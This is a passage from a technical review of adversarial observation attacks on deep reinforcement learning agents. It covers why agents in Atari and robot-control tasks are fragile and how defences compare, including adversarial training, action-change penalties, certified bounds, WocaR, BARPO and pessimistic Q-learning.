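The PA-AD attack drove a Pong agent to the lowest possible score by changing each pixel by about a twentieth of a grey level. In a highway-driving task, much larger changes barely affected any agent. This difference is partly due to the strength of the attacks, but agents and tasks also differ in how easily a small error spreads and how much harm it does. Huang and colleagues found DQN the most susceptible algorithm in 2017, but later results do not give a consistent ranking. Researchers have proposed several causes that could apply to any algorithm, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

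### Many inputs and a nearly linear network

In the linear model behind FGSM, the effect of a perturbation grows with the number of inputs. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, concludes from a similar model that one fixed perturbation can mislead an agent in many different states.

Suppose each action a has a vector of weights w_a, and the agent takes the action with the highest score w_a·s. Action b is a bad choice in many states. The attacker adds t·w_b to every observation, which raises the score of b by t·‖w_b‖². Korkmaz assumes that the weight vectors are not too similar, so any other action's score rises by less than α times that amount, with α below 1. If b never trails the preferred action by more than d, the agent takes b in all of these states once

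t·(1 − α)·‖w_b‖² ≥ d

As with FGSM, a random perturbation of the same length has far less effect, typically 168 times less for an Atari agent.

Korkmaz tested the idea on double DQN agents in six Atari games. She searched for a small perturbation that changed the agent's action in one state, then added it to every observation in another episode. Gaussian noise with the same l2 norm as these perturbations did little harm. In the table, 0 means no loss and 1 means a drop to the score an agent would get by choosing the worst action in every state.

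| Game | New perturbation in each state | One perturbation, same game | One perturbation, another game | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In every game except TimePilot, a single perturbation did at least as much harm as a new one in each state. Perturbations from a different game also did far more harm than noise. However, these results come from a method that favours changes to few pixels, and the harm depends on how the attacker searches. With the Carlini–Wagner method, the harm from a single perturbation was only 0.12 in BankHeist and 0.02 in JamesBond.

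Korkmaz concludes that agents learn the same "non-robust features" in different games. These are patterns that help an agent choose actions, but a small change to the input can create or remove them. She found similar results across variants of the DQN architecture, but all the agents were DQN variants playing Atari games, so the shared weaknesses may come partly from the type of network and the image format.

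### Small gaps between Q-values

A DQN changes its action when a perturbation closes the gap between the highest Q-value and another one. For the preferred action a*, the gap to action a is

g_a(s) = Q(s,a*) − Q(s,a)

*Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference* (2021) uses these gaps to estimate how large a perturbation must be to change the agent's action. If a perturbation of size 1 can reduce the gap g_a(s) by at most L_a, then no perturbation smaller than the lowest g_a(s)/L_a can change the agent's action. A small gap therefore makes an agent fragile only if it is small relative to the slope L_a. Multiplying every reward by ten would multiply both the gaps and the slopes by ten, leaving the agent just as easy to attack.

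Many gaps in reinforcement learning are small because the agent can correct a wrong step later, as the car can in the middle of its lane. An attacker can easily change the agent's choice when the gap is small, but one such change loses the agent little reward. Where a wrong step would lose more, the gap is wider and the attacker needs a larger perturbation. Small gaps can explain why attackers change so many actions, but they do not by themselves explain why the reward collapses, unless the network's Q-values are wrong or the small losses add up.

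An agent's fragility also depends on how it turns scores into actions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the total variation distance between a DQN's normal and attacked policies in a given state is always either 0 or 1. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 5.0 and 4.9, and a perturbation swaps these values. A DQN would switch entirely from the first action to the second. An agent that sampled from a softmax of the same values would take the better action with a probability of 0.475 instead of 0.525.

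### Are agents more sensitive than classifiers?

The PA-AD paper argues that agents are much more vulnerable than image classifiers and attributes this to the training loss. A classifier's cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct label's score rises further above the others, which encourages a wide gap. A DQN's loss trains it to satisfy the Bellman equation and doesn't reward a wide gap between the values of different actions.

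One experiment compared the fragility of a DQN trained on Pong with that of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using similar network architectures. Each trial used 100-step PGD to push the network towards a randomly selected wrong output. At an l-infinity budget of 0.005, a little over one grey level, the attack succeeded every time against the DQN and 15 per cent of the time against the classifier.

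The difference is large, but the experiment does not show that the loss caused it. The Pong agent had 28,224 inputs and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so we would expect the agent to be more sensitive from the linear argument alone. The explanation based on gaps also assumes that the two networks have similar slopes, which is hard to check because one outputs reward estimates and the other outputs label scores.

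The same researchers suggest that small networks make agents more fragile. A standard DQN has three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, while some image classifiers have about a hundred layers. Network size may well matter, but it cannot explain the result on Pong and CIFAR-10, because the two networks had similar designs.

### Observations that never occurred in training

An Atari agent sees the game from the same position in every training episode. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) applies ordinary image changes that such an agent would not have seen in training: small shifts and rotations, blur, compression, and changes in perspective, brightness and contrast. None of these changes is computed from the agent's weights.

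In JamesBond, moving the image by one pixel removed 87 per cent of the agent's score above the game's minimum, while the optimised Carlini–Wagner attack removed 45 per cent. In BankHeist, a rotation of 1.4 degrees removed 99.7 per cent, and the Carlini–Wagner attack removed 98.2 per cent. Results in the other three games were also close to those of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Each average covers ten runs, and the JamesBond figures have wide margins of error.

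For some settings, Korkmaz seems generous in calling the changes imperceptible, a description supported by a measure that approximates human judgements of similarity. In Riverraid, the brightness change multiplied each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracted 275. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, this turns every pixel below about 115 black.

A shift or rotation moves every edge in the image together, so it may change the features the network uses to locate objects, whereas the effects of random noise on different pixels mostly cancel. Unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the harm from shifts and rotations, since Gaussian noise is also absent from training and did little harm in the experiments on shared weaknesses.

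### Errors that build up over an episode

An agent's mistake changes the state it has to continue from, whereas a classifier's mistake on one image doesn't affect the next. Suppose an attack causes a fatal error in 1 per cent of steps. A classifier with that error rate would be 99 per cent accurate, but an agent that has to survive 300 steps would succeed with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If the agent could recover from each error, the same attack might barely reduce its success rate.

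The kind of error matters as well as the number of errors. In Korkmaz's JamesBond experiment, using a new perturbation in each state reduced the agent's performance by 0.10, while repeating one perturbation reduced it by 0.61. The new perturbations caused various wrong actions, but the repeated one kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, 71 per cent of the changed decisions shifted to a single action, and the agent got stuck in a state where almost any other action would probably have freed it.

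These cases suggest that consistent errors do more harm than varied ones. A cleaner test would fix the number of wrong actions and vary only their order and direction.

### Where the weak points go after adversarial training

In a series of studies, Korkmaz found that when Atari agents were trained to resist perturbations, the features that made them fragile partly moved instead of disappearing. The agents were trained with the method of Zhang and colleagues, which adds a penalty whenever a permitted perturbation could raise another action's Q-value above, or close to, that of the preferred action.

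*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) uses a Fourier transform to compare the smallest perturbations that change the actions of ordinary and adversarially trained agents. The transform splits an image into wave patterns, where low frequencies correspond to broad patches of light and dark, and high frequencies to rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the perturbations for adversarially trained agents contained more low frequencies than those for ordinary agents.

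This fits the later results on brightness, which is a low-frequency change. In Korkmaz's tests, raising every pixel by between 3.1 and 20 made an adversarially trained agent's performance collapse almost completely but had a negligible effect on an ordinary agent. But at the blur setting used for BankHeist, an agent adversarially trained with Zhang and colleagues' method lost 0.3 per cent of its score, while an ordinary agent lost 98 per cent.

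To locate the sensitive pixels, Korkmaz set each pixel to zero in turn and recorded

K(i,j) = Q(s,a*) − Q(s,a′)

Here a′ is the action that the agent prefers once pixel (i,j) is zero. Both Q-values use the original observation, so K measures the estimated cost of the changed decision. Korkmaz then divided the l1 norm of the resulting map by its l2 norm. The square of this ratio is the number of equally sensitive pixels that would give the same result, out of 7,056 on the screen:

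| Game | Ordinary agent | Adversarially trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |

Adversarial training concentrated the sensitivity in far fewer pixels. The ratio does not measure how sensitive those pixels are, so it can't be used to rank the agents by robustness. The maps also show that in RoadRunner, the ordinary agent was most sensitive to a part of the screen that its character can never reach.

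Sensitivity also varies over time. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collected the gradient of the attack loss J in every state over ten episodes and looked for the direction z of length 1 that maximises

(1/n)·Σ_i (z·∇J(s_i))²

The direction along which an agent is most sensitive on average can change from one run to the next. In Freeway, the agent in a second run was 99 per cent as sensitive along the first run's direction as along the second run's own. In Pong the figure was only 49 per cent, so the agent's main weakness there depended heavily on the states it visited. Attacks changed the direction further. In BankHeist the figure was 84 per cent between two normal runs, but between 17 and 34 per cent when one of them was under attack.

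Adversarially trained agents still had such directions, but at different places on the screen. In RoadRunner and Freeway, their gradients also varied much more in size from state to state than those of ordinary agents. An attacker who can choose when to act might exploit the states with the largest gradients, even if the agent is less sensitive in most others.

### Three algorithms in one benchmark

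These sensitivity studies mostly concern DQN agents and image inputs. The RoAd-RL benchmark, which Mohan and colleagues released in June 2026, covers DQN, PPO and SAC on two tasks with few inputs, LunarLander and highway driving. The team trained one agent with default settings for each combination of algorithm and task.

The researchers tested six agents under four conditions: no attack, FGSM, PGD and JSMA, a sparse attack that changes only the two most influential inputs in each iteration. They combined these with eight defence settings, including no defence, for a total of 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 configurations. Each configuration ran for 40 episodes with each of three random seeds at each of five budgets from 0 to 0.05, which gives 600 episodes per configuration and 115,200 in total.

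One measure of robustness plots the average return against the attack budget and divides the area under this curve by the area for an unattacked agent. This ratio can be high even when the return collapses at larger budgets. For example, an agent that kept its full score up to a budget of 0.025 and then fell in a straight line to zero at 0.05 would get 0.75.

Most of the defences filter the observation after the attacker has changed it. The table shows some of the most informative combinations:

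| Filter | DQN, LunarLander, FGSM | SAC, LunarLander, PGD | DQN, highway, FGSM | SAC, highway, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Average of last 3 observations | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Median of last 5 observations | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Added Gaussian noise | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Clipping of outliers | −0.45 | −0.85 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
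| Detection and replacement | −2.02 | −0.63 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Without a filter, SAC on LunarLander had the worst result in the benchmark, even though its attacker had the tighter limit. Mohan and colleagues used an l2 budget for agents with continuous actions and an l-infinity budget for the others. With eight inputs, an l-infinity attacker can move the observation up to √8 (about 2.8) times as far as an l2 attacker with the same budget. The benchmark doesn't show that SAC is generally more fragile than DQN, because it has only one agent of each kind and SAC played a version of the game with continuous actions. The ranking also depends on the attack, since FGSM harmed DQN more than SAC.

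Several filters did more damage than the attacks. With outlier clipping, the DQN lander had similar results under all three attacks (−0.45 under FGSM, −0.47 under PGD and −0.50 under JSMA), so most of the loss must have come from the filter. Results can be negative because a lander that crashes can finish with a negative score. The detector replaces a suspicious observation with the last one it accepted, so if it flags normal movement as an attack, the lander has to steer by old data. Rounding to 16 levels probably removes detail that a lander needs close to the ground, and Mohan and colleagues suggest that rounding suits images better.

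Averaging recent observations was the most reliable filter on LunarLander, where it raised SAC's result under PGD from 0.59 to 0.75. On the highway task, the same filter cut SAC's score by almost half. The attacks were not adapted to the filters, so an attacker who planned for them might undo some of the gain.

### Scores that look like robustness

The PPO agent on LunarLander had the highest ratio of attacked to normal return in the benchmark, at up to 1.47, but this does not show that it was robust, because it had learned the task poorly. Its best average return over 200 episodes in training was 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC. Mohan and colleagues describe the trained agent as close to a random baseline.

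PPO's unattacked score was probably well below 122.5. With outlier clipping, PPO scored about −16.6 times its unattacked score. If the unattacked score was 122.5, PPO averaged about −2,000 points with clipping, while DQN and SAC averaged roughly −120 and −250 with the same filter, assuming their unattacked scores matched their training averages. If PPO also fell to about −200, its unattacked score was only about 12, and a gain of four points would raise its score to 1.33 times that level. Larger perturbations eventually made PPO's performance collapse too.

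The highway results need a different explanation. PPO's score there never changed, probably because the agent hardly used its observations. SAC clearly did use them, because some filters removed most of its score, yet none of the three attacks reduced its reward. Either no perturbation within the budget does much harm, or these attacks failed to find one that does.

A failed attack does not show whether the agent is robust or the attack is too weak. The three attacks in RoAd-RL could miss a serious weakness, as MAD did on Walker2d, because they follow the gradient of a loss that does not include the reward and do not plan ahead.

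Gradients can also mislead an attacker about where to search. If PGD takes T steps with lengths ℓ_i and directions u_i, each u_i having length 1, the squared distance it covers is

Σ_i ℓ_i² + 2·Σ_{i<j} ℓ_i·ℓ_j·(u_i·u_j)

A hundred steps of length 0.01 cover a distance of 1 if they all point the same way, but only 0.1 if they are at right angles to each other. When successive steps point in opposite directions, the attack makes almost no progress.

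Zou and colleagues measured this effect in their image classifiers. With ordinary training, the cosine similarity between successive PGD gradients was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. With policy-gradient training it was about −0.2, so each step tended to undo part of the one before. Policy-gradient training also made the gradients about a sixth as long.

The classifier trained by reinforcement learning resisted PGD better than the ordinary classifier, but other attacks removed this advantage. A stronger gradient attack that adapts as it runs cut its accuracy to 17 per cent and the ordinary classifier's to 15 per cent. Square Attack, which changes random patches of the image and needs no gradients, cut both to about 12 per cent. Perturbations transferred from the ordinary classifier cut the reinforcement-learning classifier's accuracy to 8 per cent.

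## How well do defences hold against strong attacks?

Researchers first tried to protect agents with adversarial training, a method from image classification in which a network learns from attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones. The simplest version can make an agent perform much worse even when it isn't attacked. Zhang and colleagues perturbed a PPO agent's observations at half of its training steps. On Hopper, the agent then averaged 174 points without any attack, compared with 3,168 for an ordinary agent. When they attacked at every training step, it averaged 6. Attacking at half of the steps also cut the unattacked score from 4,620 to −11 on Walker2d and from 5,271 to 234 on Humanoid.

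The choice of attack may be part of the cause. The training attack minimised V(ŝ), which barely harmed an already trained Walker2d agent, yet an agent trained under it never learned to walk. This is possibly because the critic keeps changing during training, which changes the false observations and leaves the agent no stable pattern to learn from.

Adversarial training did little for other algorithms either. A DQN agent that trained with attacks on half of its frames scored 10.1 in Pong instead of 21, and ten-step PGD still reduced its score to −21. A DDPG agent that trained under constant attack on Hopper scored 24 under the strongest test attack, while an ordinary agent scored 606.

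### Why no policy may be best in every state

Even with perfect training, a designer may have to choose which states to protect. Zhang and colleagues prove this with their three-state example, in which the agent earns 1 for leaving S1 and 1 for staying in S2 or S3. The attacker may show any state in place of any other. These are the values of four policies under the optimal adversary, with a discount factor of 0.99:

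| Policy | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Six of the eight deterministic policies stay in some states and move on in others, so the attacker can always cause the unrewarded action, and all six have value 0 in every state. The other two take the same action whatever they observe, and both do worse than the coin toss in S1. So no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin toss in every state, whereas without an attacker one always would.

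No stochastic policy is best in every state either. To have a value of 100 in S2 and S3, a policy must always stay there. To have any value in S1, it must sometimes move on when it sees S1. But the attacker can then show S1 while the agent is in S2 or S3, so the agent will sometimes leave.

A designer who knows where episodes start can still rank policies by their average value. If all three starting states are equally likely, always staying has an average value of 66.7, and tossing a coin has an average value of 50. The theorem also covers only policies that depend on the current observation alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that policies with memory might do better.

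*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* builds on later theory that restricts the attacker to perturbations that leave the optimal action unchanged. Under this restriction, one policy is best in every state under attack, and it is also the best policy without an attacker. The three-state attacker violates the restriction because it shows the agent S1 when the agent is in S2, and the two states need different actions. An attacker with a fixed budget can also violate it wherever two nearby states need different actions.

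### What the bound on lost value guarantees

The theorem behind Zhang and colleagues' MAD attack limits the loss of value to a multiple of D_TV, the largest distance the attacker can create between the normal and the attacked action probabilities. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, that multiple is

2·[1 + 0.99/0.0001] = 19,802

Values then lie between −100 and 100, so an attacker can never reduce a value by more than 200. The bound is below 200 only if D_TV is below 200/19,802, or about 1 per cent. At larger distances the bound still holds but adds no information.

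To guarantee a distance of at most 1 per cent for a robot with Gaussian actions, the KL divergence must stay below about 0.0002, which allows a single torque to shift by only 0.02 standard deviations. If an attack changes a DQN's action in even one state, the distance rises to 1 and the bound becomes useless. The theorem supports training agents to keep their actions steady, but it rarely guarantees a useful score.

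### Penalising changes in the action

Zhang and colleagues add a penalty, or regulariser, to the ordinary training loss. For each state the agent has visited, they look for the permitted observation ŝ that changes the action most, then train the network to reduce that change. The measure of change depends on the algorithm:

- **PPO:** the KL divergence between the action distributions for s and ŝ, which is also what the MAD attack maximises.
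- **DDPG:** the distance between the two actions, ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂.
- **DQN:** the lead that a rival action can gain over the preferred action a*, with a floor at −c:

max{ max_ŝ max_{a≠a*} [Q(ŝ,a) − Q(ŝ,a*)], −c }

Suppose c = 1 and the car near the right-hand line should steer left. If steering left is still ahead by 0.4 under the worst permitted reading, the penalty is −0.4, and training adjusts the weights to widen the lead. Once the lead is at least 1 for every permitted reading, the penalty stays at −1 and no longer affects the weights.

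Finding the exact observation ŝ that most changes a neural network's output is too hard, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it in two ways. One is to search with noisy gradient steps, which may miss the worst case. The other is to calculate an upper bound on the change in output. This bound holds for every permitted observation but may overestimate how large the change can be.

A small network shows how such bounds work. Let x₁ lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. The first hidden unit, h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), then lies between 0.4 and 1.0, and the second, k = max(0, x₁ + x₂), lies between 0.6 and 1.0. If a rival action's lead over the chosen one is h − k − 0.3, these intervals give it an upper bound of 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.1, which does not rule out a change of action. But h and k depend on the same inputs, so h cannot be at its highest when k is at its lowest. The lead equals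 x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.3, which never exceeds −0.1, so the action cannot change. Zhang and colleagues use a tighter method, which takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network.

The table gives each PPO agent's average score without an attack, followed by its score under the strongest of five attacks:

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Penalty found by search | Penalty from bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
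| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

Both penalties raised scores under attack on every task, and on Humanoid they also raised the score without an attack. The penalty based on search did better under attack than the one based on bounds, perhaps because loose bounds also penalise changes that no attacker could cause. The tests did not include SA-RL or PA-AD, which are later attacks.

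### Actions that no permitted attack can change

The upper bounds can also certify individual actions after training. If the bound on every rival's lead is zero or less, no permitted observation can change a DQN's action at that step. Zhang and colleagues tested their DQN agents with a budget of one grey level. Except in the last column, the figures are average scores under ten-step PGD:

| Game | Adversarial training | Penalty found by search | Penalty from bounds | Actions certified with bounds |
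|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 23.7 | 30.0 | 100% |
| Bank Heist | 9 | 1,006 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 14 | 20,402 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

In Pong, this attack lowers an undefended DQN's score from 21 to −21, while both regularised agents keep the full 21 points. A better attack might still have beaten the agent trained with the search-based penalty, because none of its actions had a certificate. Every action of the agent trained with bounds had one in the test episodes, so no observation attack within one grey level could have lowered its score in those episodes.

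This guarantee covers only the episodes that were played, not every possible starting position. It also quickly becomes impractical to compute once some actions lack a certificate. If the attacker could cause either of two actions at each of 30 steps, finding the worst total reward could mean checking 2³⁰ continuations, or about a billion. In RoadRunner, more than half of the actions had no certificate.

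With continuous actions, the bounds limit how far an attack can move a torque or steering angle. Guaranteeing a minimum reward would also require a bound on how the changed torque affects the robot and its surroundings, which Zhang and colleagues leave as an open problem.

A certificate also covers only the perturbations it was calculated for. The brightness changes that broke such agents in Korkmaz's tests were larger than one grey level. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested regularised DQN agents against perturbations of three grey levels. In Pong, PA-AD lowered the score only to 18.7. In Bank Heist, the agent scored 1,176 points under PGD but only 489 under PA-AD.

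### Training against an attacker that learns

A penalty on changed actions treats all changes alike and does not look ahead. ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), from the 2021 study that introduced SA-RL, trains the agent against an attacker that plans over the whole episode. It repeats two stages:

1. Freeze the agent and train the attacker to lower its reward.
2. Freeze the attacker and train the agent to earn reward despite the false observations.

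Sun and colleagues replaced the SA-RL attacker with PA-AD and called the result PA-ATLA. They compared it with Zhang and colleagues' regularised PPO and with the strongest version of ATLA, which also has a memory and the action penalty. Each cell gives the average score under SA-RL, then under PA-AD:

| Task | Regularised PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 / 856 | 1,772 / 1,232 | 1,529 / 2,521 |
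| Walker2d | 2,908 / 1,042 | 3,663 / 1,224 | 3,450 / 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 / 2,512 | 5,058 / 2,576 | 4,872 / 3,840 |
| Ant | 2,511 / −1,296 | 3,765 / 220 | 3,694 / 2,986 |

The regularised Ant agent scored 4,292 without an attack. It kept more than half of that reward under SA-RL, but PA-AD drove it to −1,296 with the same budget. ATLA's Ant agent, which had trained against SA-RL, fell from 3,765 to 220. Retrained KataGo networks similarly resisted known adversaries but lost to new ones.

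PA-ATLA did best under PA-AD on all four tasks, but it had been trained against that attack. On Hopper, it scored 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL, so its worst-case score is at most 1,529. A fair test of a defence needs attacks that differ from those used to train it. Liang and colleagues observed that the PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d hopped on one leg, and suggested that it might have adapted too closely to one attacker.

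A single defended agent can also be unrepresentative of its training method. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* retrained regularised PPO on Ant and reported the median of 17 agents, which scored 5,367 without an attack and 2,355 under PA-AD. Sun and colleagues had measured −1,296 under the same attack. A weaker attacker probably doesn't explain the difference, because PA-AD reduced the ordinary PPO agent to −3,107 in the newer study, compared with −2,580 in Sun and colleagues' tests. The newer study may have had better agents or tuning. Sun and colleagues showed that PA-AD can defeat a regularised agent, but not that every agent trained this way will fail so badly.

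### Learning which situations an attacker could exploit

An agent can be hard to mislead and still choose a dangerous route. In the delivery example, the bridge was worth 9 without an attack and 4 with an attacker on it, while the detour was worth 6 either way. A penalty on changed actions might make the robot act more consistently on the bridge, but it gives it no reason to avoid the bridge.

Liang and colleagues add that reason in WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning). They train a second critic to estimate the value of each action under continued attack:

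Q_w(s,a) = E[R(s,a) + γ·min_{a′∈A_adv(s′)} Q_w(s′,a′)]

Here A_adv(s′) is the set of actions that some permitted observation would cause in s′. The critic estimates value under an attacker that always picks the worst of them. Liang and colleagues estimate the set with the same kind of network bounds that certify actions, so they don't need to train an attacker or gather extra experience. Because the bounds are loose, the computed set may include actions that no attacker could cause, which makes the value estimate pessimistic.

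The agent then learns from both critics. If training adds w times the worst-case value to the ordinary value, the bridge is worth 9 + 4w and the detour 6 + 6w, so the robot prefers the detour when w is above 1.5. By choosing w, the designer decides how much ordinary reward to give up for safety.

WocaR also weights the action penalty by how much the choice of action matters in each state:

w(s) = max_a Q(s,a) − min_a Q(s,a)

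For the car, this weight is 10 near the right-hand line and close to 0 in the middle of the lane. Training therefore protects the decisions that a strategically timed attacker would target. On HalfCheetah, removing the weight made the agent less robust, and adding it to Zhang and colleagues' regulariser improved that method.

When the PA-AD attack could change each pixel by up to three grey levels, the WocaR agent scored 754 points in Bank Heist, compared with 489 for the regularised DQN. In Pong, they scored 19.7 and 18.7. WocaR took about 18 hours to train, compared with 35 for the regularised DQN. On three robot tasks, WocaR needed half as many training steps as ATLA.

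### How much ordinary performance robustness costs

If the aim is to do well under the worst attack, training directly against that attack would seem the best approach. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* calls this approach ARPO (adversarially robust policy optimisation) and finds that it often stops at poor policies. The study compared it with several other methods, using the same budgets throughout. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then the lowest score under six attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD:

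| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| ARPO | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| Regularised PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

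ARPO lowered the ordinary score by 32 to 72 per cent. On Ant, the strongest attack then reduced the remaining score by less than 4 per cent. ARPO's Ant agent was the most robust in the table by that relative measure, but its score was already low. The regularised agent scored higher even under its worst attack, as it did on Hopper and HalfCheetah. ARPO's low worst-case scores therefore suggest that it failed to find good policies, since policies with higher worst-case scores, its own standard, existed.

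The study attributes this to gradient training, which moves the policy in small steps and can stop where no small step improves the result. Most policies on the way to a good one are fragile and score low against the strongest adversary. The agent may therefore have to pass through much worse policies to reach a better one, which gradient steps will not do. In a problem with only two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended up at the same poor solution.

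BARPO, the study's own method, trains against a weaker adversary that uses the MAD attack's objective instead of minimising reward. The agent still learns to earn reward under attack, but the scores of fragile policies fall less sharply. BARPO also includes the ordinary PPO objective. Even without it, BARPO's unattacked scores were 75 to 156 per cent higher than ARPO's, and its worst-case scores were 4 to 209 per cent higher.

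These results suggest that Zhang and colleagues' early failure does not rule out training under attack as a defence, and the choice of adversary matters a lot. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, also weakens the attack during training.

BARPO had the best worst-case score on all four tasks, although its lead over regularised PPO on Hopper was only 54 points. WocaR clearly beat regularised PPO only on HalfCheetah, and it did worse on Ant. BARPO's designers ran this comparison and tested each agent against only six attacks. On Ant, BARPO's scores under PA-AD had a standard deviation of 757 across episodes, so its 470-point lead over regularised PPO is uncertain.

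### Deciding cautiously at test time

All of these methods change the weights during training and leave the agent to act on the observation it receives. Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng took another approach in 2024 with belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning. Their agent assumes that the observation may be false and keeps a set M of states it might really be in. It then picks the action whose worst value over that set is highest:

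arg max_a min_{m∈M} Q(m,a)

Suppose the car is 0.8 metres from the centre and the attacker shifts its reading to 0.5, which made an ordinary agent hold straight. An agent that allows for errors of up to 0.3 metres considers every position between 0.2 and 0.8. Holding straight is worth 1.9 at 0.8 metres, while steering left is worth about 10 everywhere in the range, because a car near the centre has time to correct. The agent therefore steers left, and the attack fails.

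Using earlier readings can shrink the set of possible true states. Suppose the car's possible positions one step earlier ranged from 0.6 to 1.0 metres from the centre, and its last action moved it 0.1 metres to the left. It must now be between 0.5 and 0.9 metres from the centre. The new reading rules out anything above 0.8, which leaves 0.5 to 0.8. If the set is calculated from the car's correct dynamics and the attacker's actual budget, it always contains the true state.

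Sun and Zheng's agent uses this worst-case rule to act and to update its Q-values during training, and again to act at test time. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, a November 2026 study they co-wrote, examines which of these uses provides the protection. It trains a second agent, PB-GT, that acts by the worst-case rule in training but updates its Q-values in the ordinary way. It then tests both agents' Q-values with the worst-case rule and with the ordinary greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest Q-value at the observed state.

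The first test used a five-by-five grid with a prize worth 10, a bomb worth −10 and a cost of 1 per step. An attacker could shift the agent's reported position by one cell. The researchers trained 500 agents of each kind and 21 attackers. These are the average scores:

| Q-values from | Rule at test time | No attack | Attackers trained against this rule | Worst of 21 attacks and no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
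| Ordinary Q-learning | Greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | Greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | Cautious | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Cautious | −732 | −611 | −848 |

In the worst case, the cautious rule beat the greedy rule for 89.6 per cent of agents with pessimistic Q-values and 76.4 per cent of agents with PB-GT's Q-values. With the cautious rule in both cases, pessimistic Q-values did better than PB-GT's for 65.4 per cent of agents, and the gain in average score was smaller. Most of the protection therefore came from using the cautious rule at test time. With the greedy rule, PB-GT did only slightly better than ordinary Q-learning, so training under attack helped little by itself.

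On this grid, the defences gave only limited protection. The best average worst-case score was −744, compared with about −1,000 for an agent that wanders until the limit of 1,000 steps. The cautious agents also failed without an attack, and those using pessimistic Q-values reached the step limit in 70 per cent of such episodes. The agent usually had to consider three or four cells it might be in, and on so small a map some of them were often next to the bomb. A typical agent using the same Q-values reached the prize when it trusted its observation.

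The attackers were not optimal either. Reporting the true position, which every attacker could do, would have reduced the average score of the cautious agent with pessimistic Q-values to −687, but attackers trained against this agent reduced it only to −435. These attackers could see the agent's set of possible states. Earlier attackers that could not see it had reduced the score only to −159, so testing with only those attackers would have made the defence look much stronger.

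The cautious rule did much better on a continuous version of the grid, where an attacker could shift each coordinate by up to half a step. Across five agents, it raised the average score under a search attack from −15.4 to 0.8 with pessimistic Q-values and from −17.0 to 1.9 with PB-GT's. Without an attack, it lowered the average by only 1.6 and 0.2 points, respectively. An agent that considered every position within the budget but kept no memory scored −26.0 over ten training runs, worse than ordinary Q-learning's −20.8.

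On CartPole, the researchers applied the cautious rule to ordinary DQN weights without further training. The agents kept the full 500 points under random noise and under an attack that tried 32 perturbations at each step. With the greedy rule, the same weights scored 291 under the noise and 300 under the attack. In a smaller test on two agents, with only the pole's sensors perturbed, the cautious rule kept 500 points at a perturbation budget of 0.05, but the worst average fell to 140 at 0.10 and to 9 at 0.15.

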